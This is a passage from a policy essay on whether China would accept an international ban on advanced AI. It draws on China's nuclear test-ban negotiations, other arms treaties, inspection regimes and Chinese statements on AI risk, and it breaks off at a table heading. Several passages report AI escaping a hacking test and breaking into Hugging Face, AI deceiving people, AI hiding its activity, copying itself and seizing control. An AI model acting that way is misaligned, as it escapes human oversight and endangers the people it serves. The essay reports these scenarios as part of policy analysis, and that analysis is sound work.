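China's most unusual demand was an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for mining and digging canals. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a promising technology. Almost every other delegation objected because the same explosives could be used as weapons. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, says many delegates thought the demand was a bargaining chip but began to doubt this when they saw how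 much effort China put into it.

China gave way on 6 June 1996. The United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) records that Sha offered to accept a temporary ban if later conferences could reconsider it. Canada then worked out a compromise with China. Any member may ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful explosions, but every country at the conference must agree, and every member must then agree to amend the treaty. This let China say it had kept the option open, though nobody expected any country to use it.

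The second dispute was about spying. The treaty has its own network of monitoring stations, but the United States also wanted to use its own intelligence, including satellite pictures, to request inspections. China said that this would favour the few countries with advanced surveillance and that it had already been a victim of false American intelligence. In 1993 the United States had claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors found none.

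In September 1995 China ruled out any use of national intelligence to trigger inspections. By 6 June 1996 it was willing to accept technical data in a supporting role, if the data had been collected lawfully and other countries could check it. It remained "categorically against" information from human agents. The final text allows national technical data gathered in line with international law, a phrase the negotiators understood to exclude espionage. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, added a statement that inspections would respect national sovereignty. Johnson says this didn't fully satisfy China, which accepted it as the best deal available.

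The last dispute was over how many votes an inspection would need on the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. The chairman's draft required a simple majority, or 26 votes. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, because it feared that the United States and its allies could outvote it. North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe would hold 17 seats between them, so under the chairman's rule they would need only nine more votes to send inspectors into China.

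Sha said China would not sign unless the rule changed. He lowered his demand to three-fifths, and the United States eventually agreed to 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. This was the only substantive change to the chairman's final draft. The Independent reported that inspections were still in dispute around the time of China's last test, so China kept bargaining until it had finished the tests it wanted to protect.

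### Why China signed

In *Social States* (2007), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that Chinese officials accepted more limits on their own weapons partly because they spent more time in international security institutions. In his account, officials may copy others, seek approval and avoid embarrassment, or come to believe the arguments they hear. The test ban best fits the desire for approval, because China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades and would have looked hypocritical if it had refused to stop testing. At the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, Austria appealed to China, describing it as the only country that still intended to test.

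Accounts of the debate inside the Chinese government support this explanation. Gill and Medeiros, drawing on interviews, report that the Foreign Ministry argued China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that the leaders sided with it against the military, which had recommended more testing. But the ministry also argued that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and create a calmer world for economic growth. Gill and Medeiros found little sign that the leaders had adopted a more cooperative idea of security.

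China's nuclear tests lost it foreign aid and hurt its reputation. Japan suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995, and some analysts believe China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid further cuts. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, protested about possible environmental damage. When China announced its moratorium, it said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. But Japan never cut its low-interest loans, which were worth far more than the grants, and China completed six tests despite the protests. Foreign pressure probably made continued testing unattractive but did not force China to stop before it was ready.

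Another explanation is that China's weapons were already good enough. When the government announced the moratorium, it said China had "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report by the Chinese negotiator Zou Yunhua published by CISAC at Stanford University, says much the same. In 1999 the government added that China had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s.

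None of these statements is neutral. In 1996 Beijing wanted to reassure its own scientists, and in 1999 it was answering an American congressional report that accused it of stealing warhead designs. The timing of China's concessions is stronger evidence, because it made most of the important ones soon after announcing in June 1996 that it needed just one more test.

A rough formula shows how a country so far behind could have enough:

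warheads that reach their targets = warheads owned × share that survive an attack × share that get past defences

As an invented example, if 10% of 300 warheads survived and half of those got through, 15 would land. Few governments would risk losing 15 cities, however much better their own warheads were. If missile defences stopped 90% of the surviving warheads, only three would land, which is why Chinese scientists worried about missile defences. But China could respond with more missiles, better hiding places or decoys, none of which requires a nuclear test. Eric Arnett, writing for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, likewise thought that modernising missiles and other delivery systems was by then more important than modernising warheads.

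Computer simulation is the weakest of the explanations. India's ambassador complained in June 1996 that China and France had used their last tests partly to collect data for computer models, but India was preparing to reject the treaty and wanted to show that the treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, speculates that China expected a technical breakthrough that would let it stop testing. Zou says China would keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests, but the summary of her report doesn't explain how. Simulation may have made the decision easier for China, but it was a much better substitute for the United States, which had far more test results to build on.

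The most likely explanation is that China's leaders signed because refusing would have damaged the country's standing, and that they could accept a ban because their weapons were adequate. They still overruled people who knew the weapons well, so China did give something up, but only after a final round of tests had reduced the loss.

### A moratorium without a treaty in force

China has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in October 1999. Two weeks later Sha said that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would help, The Independent reported. In 2010 China's Foreign Ministry promised in *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* to keep promoting ratification. The China Daily article blamed the delay on American behaviour and predicted that China would definitely follow if the United States ratified.

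The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. China, Russia and Britain had insisted during the negotiations that every country able to test must join first, although India had made clear it would probably refuse. India, Pakistan and North Korea still haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Monitoring stations operate around the world, but nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect, so the voting rule China fought for has never been used.

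In February 2026 the United States accused China of breaking its moratorium. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China hid its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume US tests.

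The public evidence is thin. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes a magnitude 2.75 seismic event at Lop Nur, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. A State Department official said there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but considered a natural event still possible because the signal was weak and came from one station. The international organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network had detected two tiny events 12 seconds apart and said it couldn't determine their cause from that data alone.

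The American research institute CSIS found no evidence of the alleged 2020 test in satellite pictures, according to Mondo's *Svjetska sila u tajnosti izvela nuklearni test*. The US government may have more convincing secret intelligence, but the published evidence doesn't prove that China carried out a test.

States might dispute whether even a confirmed explosion broke the treaty, because the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told NPR that China and Russia may think very small nuclear chain reactions are permitted. In the negotiations, however, China accepted wording that the other delegations understood to ban explosions of any yield, and reminded them that it had always opposed a yield threshold.

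In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China had been discussing the suspected tests confidentially. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that at the end of that month the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2017, and both Beijing and Washington still say they observe a moratorium. But President Trump has said that the United States should test on equal terms with China and Russia.

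If the accusation is true, China may have decided that its 1996 designs were no longer enough. It certainly wants more warheads. Mondo cites Pentagon estimates that the arsenal will grow from about 600 warheads to 1,500 by 2035. A test ban doesn't limit how many warheads a country has, so this growth doesn't violate it, but it shows that a government's idea of a sufficient arsenal can change. New Paradigms Forum's *Thinking About China's Nuclear Weapons Policy* suggests that China's small arsenal may always have been a stopgap.

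### Whether AI can be good enough

Like the test ban, the ban on advanced AI would stop improvement while allowing wider use of what already exists. China could keep building the warheads it had tested, much as it could keep running its existing models under the AI ban. By signing in 1996, China also accepted staying behind the United States, which had conducted more than twenty times as many tests. A Chinese negotiator therefore couldn't claim that Beijing never accepts a lasting technical disadvantage.

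Being behind in warheads matters little to a country that can still retaliate, but an economy can almost always use cheaper or more capable AI. Some applications do reach a point where a better model adds little, such as a factory camera that already catches nearly every faulty part. A model for finding weaknesses in software is different because its value depends on how good the other side's defences are. A general model will be used for both kinds of work, so there is no obvious level of capability at which China could say it had enough.

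A worldwide halt could partly create a sufficient level of AI capability by stopping the competition. Chinese models that are adequate against today's American models would stay adequate if neither side trained better ones. This would matter more for military uses than for economic growth or care for the elderly, where better models would be useful even without a rival. It would also depend on both sides obeying the ban, because a secret American training run could leave China's models far behind, whereas a secret American nuclear test in 2000 would have done little to weaken China's ability to retaliate.

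An AI ban would need stronger verification than the test ban, and China fought for two years over test-ban inspections that were meant only as a last resort. The test ban's monitoring stations can detect explosions from hundreds of miles away, while the MIRI draft would put inspectors inside data centres. The AI ban would also affect large private companies and much of the economy, whereas the test ban mainly affected one small state-run industry.

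Negotiations for an AI ban could prompt a rush like China's last round of nuclear tests. If Beijing decided to sign, it might first want two or three years to train better models, so that it could freeze its AI at a level it found acceptable. Washington would probably want the same. Six more Chinese tests did little to change the danger from nuclear weapons, but a last race to train the best possible models could produce the superintelligence that the ban was meant to prevent.

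## Other arms agreements China joined or refused

In March 1992, four years before it signed the test ban, China joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and forbids its other members to acquire them. China was one of the five, having tested its first weapon in 1964, but it had spent two decades denouncing the treaty as a scheme to protect the superpowers' monopoly.

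Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of China. It kept its warheads, went on testing and admitted no inspectors to its weapons sites. It did have to stop helping other countries get the bomb, which American officials believed it had done for Pakistan in the 1980s. Staying out had also become awkward. China was diplomatically isolated after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and France announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty that had not joined.

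China held out for better terms before joining the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones, CFCs, were a cheap input for refrigerators and foam, which China expected to make in huge quantities. It joined in June 1991, a year after the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Those countries also had ten extra years to comply. China ended most CFC production in 2007, ahead of schedule, but some foam makers later went back to CFCs. In 2019 scientists used air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the resulting emissions to eastern China.

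The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI ban, because it subjects private industry to foreign inspection. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, according to *la République populaire de Chine*, a page by the OPCW, which runs the inspections. The United States ratified it on the same day as China.

China gave up some chemical weapons capacity, though apparently not much. *China Chemical Overview*, by NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, reports that in 1997 China declared small facilities for producing chemical agents, which have since been destroyed under verification. An early count by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists four countries with plans to destroy stockpiles, and China isn't among them. American officials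 have sometimes doubted that China declared everything.

In return, China kept full access to trade in industrial chemicals, which the convention restricts for non-members. It also gained a claim against Japan, because the convention requires countries to pay for destroying chemical weapons they abandoned on foreign soil. Weapons that Japanese troops left behind have turned up at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and other regions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and NTI estimates that there are about 670,000 munitions at one site in Jilin province alone. Japan has missed four deadlines for meeting this obligation, according to the Chinese government's latest white paper on arms control, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025).

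### Landmines and three-way nuclear talks

China refused the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It said that a country with long land borders had a right to use mines in self-defence, and in 1998 it joined a weaker agreement that regulates them. Refusing did China little diplomatic harm because the United States, Russia and India stayed out too. China also softened any criticism by helping to clear mines in other countries. The State Council Information Office says China has assisted more than 40 countries since 1998.

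China's refusal to join nuclear talks is more recent and matters more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined a Russian offer to respect its central limits for another year, and his officials wanted new talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Two days before the treaty expired, China's Foreign Ministry called this demand "neither fair nor reasonable" (Zhang, 2026, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*). China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the refusal on 6 February, arguing that China's nuclear capabilities were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. He also accused Washington of shifting its responsibility for disarmament onto China (Fortune, 2026).

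The argument about scale is partly right. China has at least 600 warheads, according to SIPRI figures in Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A freeze would leave China with about a ninth as many as either rival. Under an equal ceiling like New START's, though, China would mainly have given up secrecy. That treaty let each side deploy 1,550 strategic warheads. China has been adding about 100 warheads a year and would need more than nine years to reach that number, even if it deployed all of them.

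Nobody seems to have offered China an equal ceiling. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, the American negotiator Thomas DiNanno wanted to address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile, which sounds more like a limit aimed at China. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, also from the association, says the NPT obliges China to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. But it also says Washington should propose two-way talks and showed no sign of having done so since 2025. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a serious offer.

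The white paper had set out the reasoning in late November 2025. It was China's first on arms control since 2005, and the first official statement of nuclear policy since China's build-up became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. The white paper argues that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep, verifiable and binding cuts first. The others should join "when conditions are ripe", but it gives no number at which that would happen. It treats openness about nuclear forces as voluntary, and openness about intentions as more useful than openness about numbers. *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) says greater transparency was never likely.

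A Chinese negotiator could apply the same doctrine to AI and ask the United States, which has more computing power, to cut first. The MIRI draft sets the same limits for everyone, so American companies would already give up more. But the white paper also opposes restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology and replacing the United Nations as the forum for arms control. A treaty run by a two-member council would conflict with that position, even with China as one of the members.

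### Autonomous weapons and military AI

China has been more willing to restrict the use of a weapon than its development. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its position paper defined them narrowly, as lethal machines that operate without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the PLA would have given up almost nothing under the ban.

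The ban on blinding lasers was similarly limited. China joined it in 1998, although a Chinese arms company was advertising such a laser in 1995. The agreement forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but, as Scher and colleagues point out, it doesn't prohibit testing them. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first also restricts use. An AI ban would be much harder to accept because it would forbid development.

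China's record on military AI declarations is inconsistent. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023 but did not join a separate American-led declaration that year. In September 2024 it attended a summit in Seoul but did not sign the resulting "Blueprint for Action". Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report, makes the document sound stronger than it was, since it wasn't legally binding and set no penalties. Among other things, the blueprint said humans should stay in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

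Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have preferred this wording because a promise about the decision leaves more room for AI in early warning and planning than one about all actions. It may also have preferred to deal directly with Washington rather than sign a text drafted largely by American allies. But China had endorsed the text from the first summit in the same series, in The Hague, so the wording seems the better explanation.

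The Lima statement did not require China to change anything that outsiders can see. According to the State Council Information Office, command of China's nuclear forces is already highly centralised under the Central Military Commission. The statement requires no inspections and no disclosure of how either side's command system works. It is useful evidence that the two leaders can agree on an AI danger, but it tells us little about whether China would accept limits on its AI.

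### What inspection costs a secretive state

The chemical convention's inspectors visit ordinary factories because a plant that makes pesticides or dyes may also be able to make weapons. The government declares its plants and what they produce. Inspectors arrive at short notice, check the records against the tanks and pipes, sometimes take samples, and usually leave within one to four days. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections (about 25 a year), 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, which the State Council Information Office says is more than any other member.

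For a company, the main risk of an inspection is losing a trade secret. A government has more to lose, because an inspector may see something secret that is unrelated to chemical weapons, or learn that a military unit is weaker than its rivals assumed. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets the host protect sensitive sites by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers.

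Secrecy is most valuable to the weaker side in a nuclear rivalry. Suppose China might have missiles at any of 100 sites, and an attacker needs two warheads for each. The attacker must use 200 warheads, but only 60 if inspectors reveal that just 30 sites have missiles. These figures are invented, but they help explain how China can welcome hundreds of inspections of its chemical plants, which it doesn't rely on to deter an attack, while refusing to say how many warheads it has.

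Data centres fall somewhere between the two. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the location of a big one is hard to keep secret. But the MIRI draft requires a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and the number and type of its chips, updated at least every 90 days. The drafters say that concentrating chips in declared places would make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement, so the PLA would see the register as a list of targets.

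The contents of a data centre are even more sensitive. The chemical convention's protections don't transfer easily, because an inspector can check a chemical tank with the computers off, but inspecting a data centre means checking the computers themselves. The table compares the two systems.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Short visits to declared sites | Ongoing access to chips in declared data centres |
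| Challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it | Goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree |
| Time before inspectors get in | Up to about five days | 24 hours |
| Staff | Interviews during a visit | Interviews, job monitoring and auditors stationed inside some organisations |
| Informants | No special protection | Protection from retaliation, and asylum abroad |
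| Who gets the findings | The inspecting organisation, under confidentiality rules | The technical body, which passes everything to Washington and Beijing |

Daily inspections of AI data centres would take far more time than chemical inspections in China do. If a chemical inspection lasts two days on average, inspectors spend about 50 days a year at Chinese sites. If China consolidated its AI chips into only 50 data centres and each had a team present every day, the total would be more than 18,000 days a year.

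The rules on intelligence would be especially hard for China to accept. In the test-ban talks, China fought to keep American spying out of the inspection process. Under the MIRI draft, both countries would use their own intelligence services for verification, and the legitimate methods include signals interception and cyber operations. Members promise not to interfere when other members use these methods within international law. They must also offer asylum to informants and their families, so the United States would have to offer it to a Chinese engineer who reported a hidden cluster.

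China could block any challenge inspection on its own territory, which it cannot do under the chemical convention, because each inspection needs the consent of both council members. Even with consent, no country has to accept more than 20 a year. But the United States could also block inspections of American sites, so China couldn't check the suspicion that matters to it most. A veto also wouldn't stop a member with credible evidence of a violation from acting against it, by force as a last resort, and the council would review the action only afterwards. The United States might treat a Chinese veto as part of that evidence.

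Taiwan would be a further difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, much as it does for the NPT under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement, but it would scrutinize one covering Taiwan's most important industry much more closely.

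### Five conditions for China's consent

These cases suggest that China joins an agreement when the duties are equal, it loses little military strength, staying out would harm its interests, somebody compensates it, and inspectors see little. The entries below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Agreement | Equal duties | Small military loss | Costly to stay out | Compensation | Little intrusion | China's choice |
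|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | No, but in China's favour | Yes | Partly | Money and extra time | Yes | Joined 1991 |
| NPT | No, but in China's favour | Yes | Yes | Recognised nuclear status | Yes | Joined 1992 |
| Test ban | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Signed 1996, never ratified |
| Chemical convention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Japanese clean-up | No | Ratified 1997 |
| Blinding-laser ban | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Joined 1998 |
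| Landmine ban | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Ban on using autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Supported 2018 |
| Seoul blueprint | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Did not sign 2024 |
| Lima statement | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Agreed 2024 |
| Three-way nuclear talks | Unknown | Unknown | No | None offered | Probably not | Refused 2026 |

Whether an agreement treats countries equally is a poor predictor of whether China will join. China joined two unequal agreements that favoured it, so it seems to object to inequality only when it is on the losing side. Compensation helped in some cases, but China signed the test ban without any. China made a clear exception to its resistance to intrusive inspections when it joined the chemical weapons convention, and it stayed out of the landmine ban even though that treaty has no routine inspections.

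China seems to join arms agreements almost only when its military would lose little. The test ban is the only agreement it accepted that its own military strongly resisted. A small military loss isn't enough, though, because China refused the Seoul blueprint, which would have required its forces to give up almost nothing. What China stood to lose by staying out fits its choices best, but that fit may be partly an illusion, because it is easy to assume, whenever China agreed, that refusing would have hurt it.

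Ten cases are too few to settle which conditions matter, because five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations and most never occur in the table. The table also omits many agreements, since China says it has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties. Several of the cases come from a few years in the 1990s, when China was poorer, isolated after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and eager for trade. The main binding arms treaty it has joined more recently, the Arms Trade Treaty, regulates exports and does not limit China's own arsenal. China joined in 2020, a year after President Trump rejected the treaty, so joining was an easy way to look more responsible than the United States.

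The MIRI draft meets some of these conditions better than others. Its limits are equal, but they would freeze an American lead. China would lose little militarily at first, but the loss might grow. The draft would make it easier to buy American chips, which Beijing doesn't much want, and it offers nothing like the ozone fund. It would also be far more intrusive than anything China has accepted. Staying out would hurt China badly only if the United States were ready to sign and most other countries followed. China would then be in roughly the same position as in 1992, when it joined the NPT.

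An AI agreement could begin with measures closer to what China already does. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and later notify each other before major training runs. China already has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned several countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Notice of a training run would reveal more than notice of a missile launch, which outsiders can see anyway, but it would not give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

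## What Chinese leaders and scientists say about extinction risk

China's leaders might accept inspectors they would otherwise refuse if they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone. They have repeatedly warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Mentions of extinction are less common and come mostly from scientists, and calls for slower development are even rarer.

It is one claim that people could lose control of AI, another that AI could cause human extinction, and a third that development should halt. A bank could lose control of a trading system and suffer heavy losses without endangering humanity, and the Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), would describe both that and a machine takeover. Someone who does fear extinction may still prefer more safety research to a halt.

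### Xi Jinping, Ding Xuexiang and the United Nations

The most authoritative statement is Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the official English text, in which Xi said that "we must" constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

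Risk was the second of his four themes. Zhong Yan (2026) lists them in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The theme reads 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, or "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure safety and controllability". The others were openness and innovation, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance.

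Xi's measures depend on somebody noticing a dangerous system in time to stop it. That may be realistic for today's systems, but supporters of a ban think it would not be for superintelligence, which might hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off. Xi could therefore be sincerely worried about loss of control and still see no need for a ban.

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, came closer to criticising the race itself. At Davos in January 2025 he said that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss rules under the United Nations so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's Box". But he also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence, which implies that the point of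 safety is to allow fast development.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That falls far short of agreeing not to build advanced AI, but a government that insists on being able to stop AI might listen to evidence that some systems can't be stopped.

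### The emergency plan and the safety framework

In February 2025 the government published a revised national emergency plan that covers AI safety incidents along with emergencies such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The AI entry is too brief to show which incidents the drafters had in mind.

A national cybersecurity standards committee first issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, warning that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version, in September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control that could threaten human survival. The September 2026 update noted a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

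The framework is guidance rather than law, and its first two versions set no limit on how capable a model could be. They also covered many ordinary problems, including biased answers and leaked data. Still, Chinese regulators had described a takeover scenario in it well before Xi's speech.

Chinese companies are pursuing the self-improvement that the 2026 update mentions. *Trump on superintelligence*, a 2026 post by jacquesthibs on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may see self-improvement as a cheaper way to build products and not expect it to produce a system they couldn't control.

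### *Qiushi* and the rest of the Party press

The strongest language in the Party press appeared in *Qiushi* in November 2026. The Party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so an article there matters more than most newspaper comment. According to jacquesthibs, who dates the article to 16 November, its central warning is that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

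Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a decision by the leadership.

Zhong wrote on the journal's website in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which, without any malice, covers the planet with them. Zhong concluded that loss of control was no longer science fiction, but that the right response was 决不是拒绝发展和使用人工智能, "by no means to refuse to develop and use AI". Zhong wrote that companies should develop it prudently and fit guardrails.

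Zhong mainly blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and says Europe regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation. China appears in this account to have the balance right, so readers could take the danger seriously without thinking that Beijing needed to change anything.

Other Party writers think the fear is mistaken. Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript*, *Qiushi*'s sister magazine, that panic about machines replacing humans comes from not understanding the technology and could lead to 战略误判 ("strategic misjudgement"). The article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI gets stronger"), describes AI as a tool of production with no independent consciousness or values. That may be true, but the paper-clip machine could cause harm without having either.

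State media also repeat American warnings. According to a translation by Cowhig, Global Times reported in September 2026 that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, though they did not consider the threat imminent. Printing the story carries little political risk, because the warning comes from Americans describing American companies.

### Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan

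Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has spoken about extinction more plainly than any Chinese official. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. He repeated the point at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, and the news site Guancha used it as a headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), or "The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed."

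Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. In a dialogue that People's Daily (2026) published in January, he said it would be better to 稍稍放慢节奏, "slow the pace slightly", and lay firm foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into ruin. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the dialogue, is subtitled "Better slow than sorry" and includes a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's.

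Zeng thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers will probably fail for superintelligence, because the raters would struggle to judge plans they couldn't follow. He hopes for a system that develops moral intuition and empathy by itself, which nobody knows how to build. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The MIRI draft is based on much the same belief.

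"Slightly" is still far from a halt of several decades. In the newspaper dialogue, the interviewer, Peng Fei, complained that some developed countries had pressed the accelerator to the floor. Zeng replied that countries with advanced technology had a greater duty to prevent blind development. He also called for an efficient international body with the power to act, which is closer to the MIRI draft's proposal than any measure on Xi's list is.

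Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". He asked for attention to "existential risks". Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. MIRI claims that all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, but the remark it quotes from Xue is much milder. He said that international agreements on AI are "fragmented" and less effective than they should be.

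Yao's latest joint statement with foreign colleagues dealt with nearer dangers. He and Zhang Yaqin, also of Tsinghua, met scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in London in April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, reports that they warned that groups with limited technical ability might master some state-level hacking methods within a year. The statement also covered biological misuse. Both dangers are reasons to control access to AI, even for people who don't think AI will turn against its makers.

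Extinction is a normal academic subject in China too. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024) describe human extinction as a possible outcome, although they think obstacles to AGI and superintelligence remain. They recommend more safety technology and international cooperation and, in line with official policy, balancing development with security.

### Scientists who oppose slowing down

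Some scientists accept the danger but draw a different conclusion. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Like Zeng, Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, but he later said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the better answer was a stronger shield. The comparison works for hacking, where defenders can also use AI, but less well if the AI can act on its own.

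Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants AI safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. Taken literally, the rule would make developers hold back capability work whenever safety fell behind, but Zhou has put his effort into safety research. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

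Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI strategy, is more openly opposed to restrictions. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not restrict it, according to the Russian news site SIA, which cites the South China Morning Post. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. This exception could be large, since people who fear superintelligence mostly fear that it would do those things.

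Outsiders can't take any of these statements as a direct report of what the leadership thinks. Logogram argues that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where top leaders haven't settled on a view. Most of the statements in the essay were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so foreigners were probably not the main target. Some scientists may also want to look far-sighted. Zeng's appearance in People's Daily is therefore good evidence that the leadership tolerates talk of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that it agrees.

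### What "safety" means

The table sorts the main statements by what the passages described above mention.

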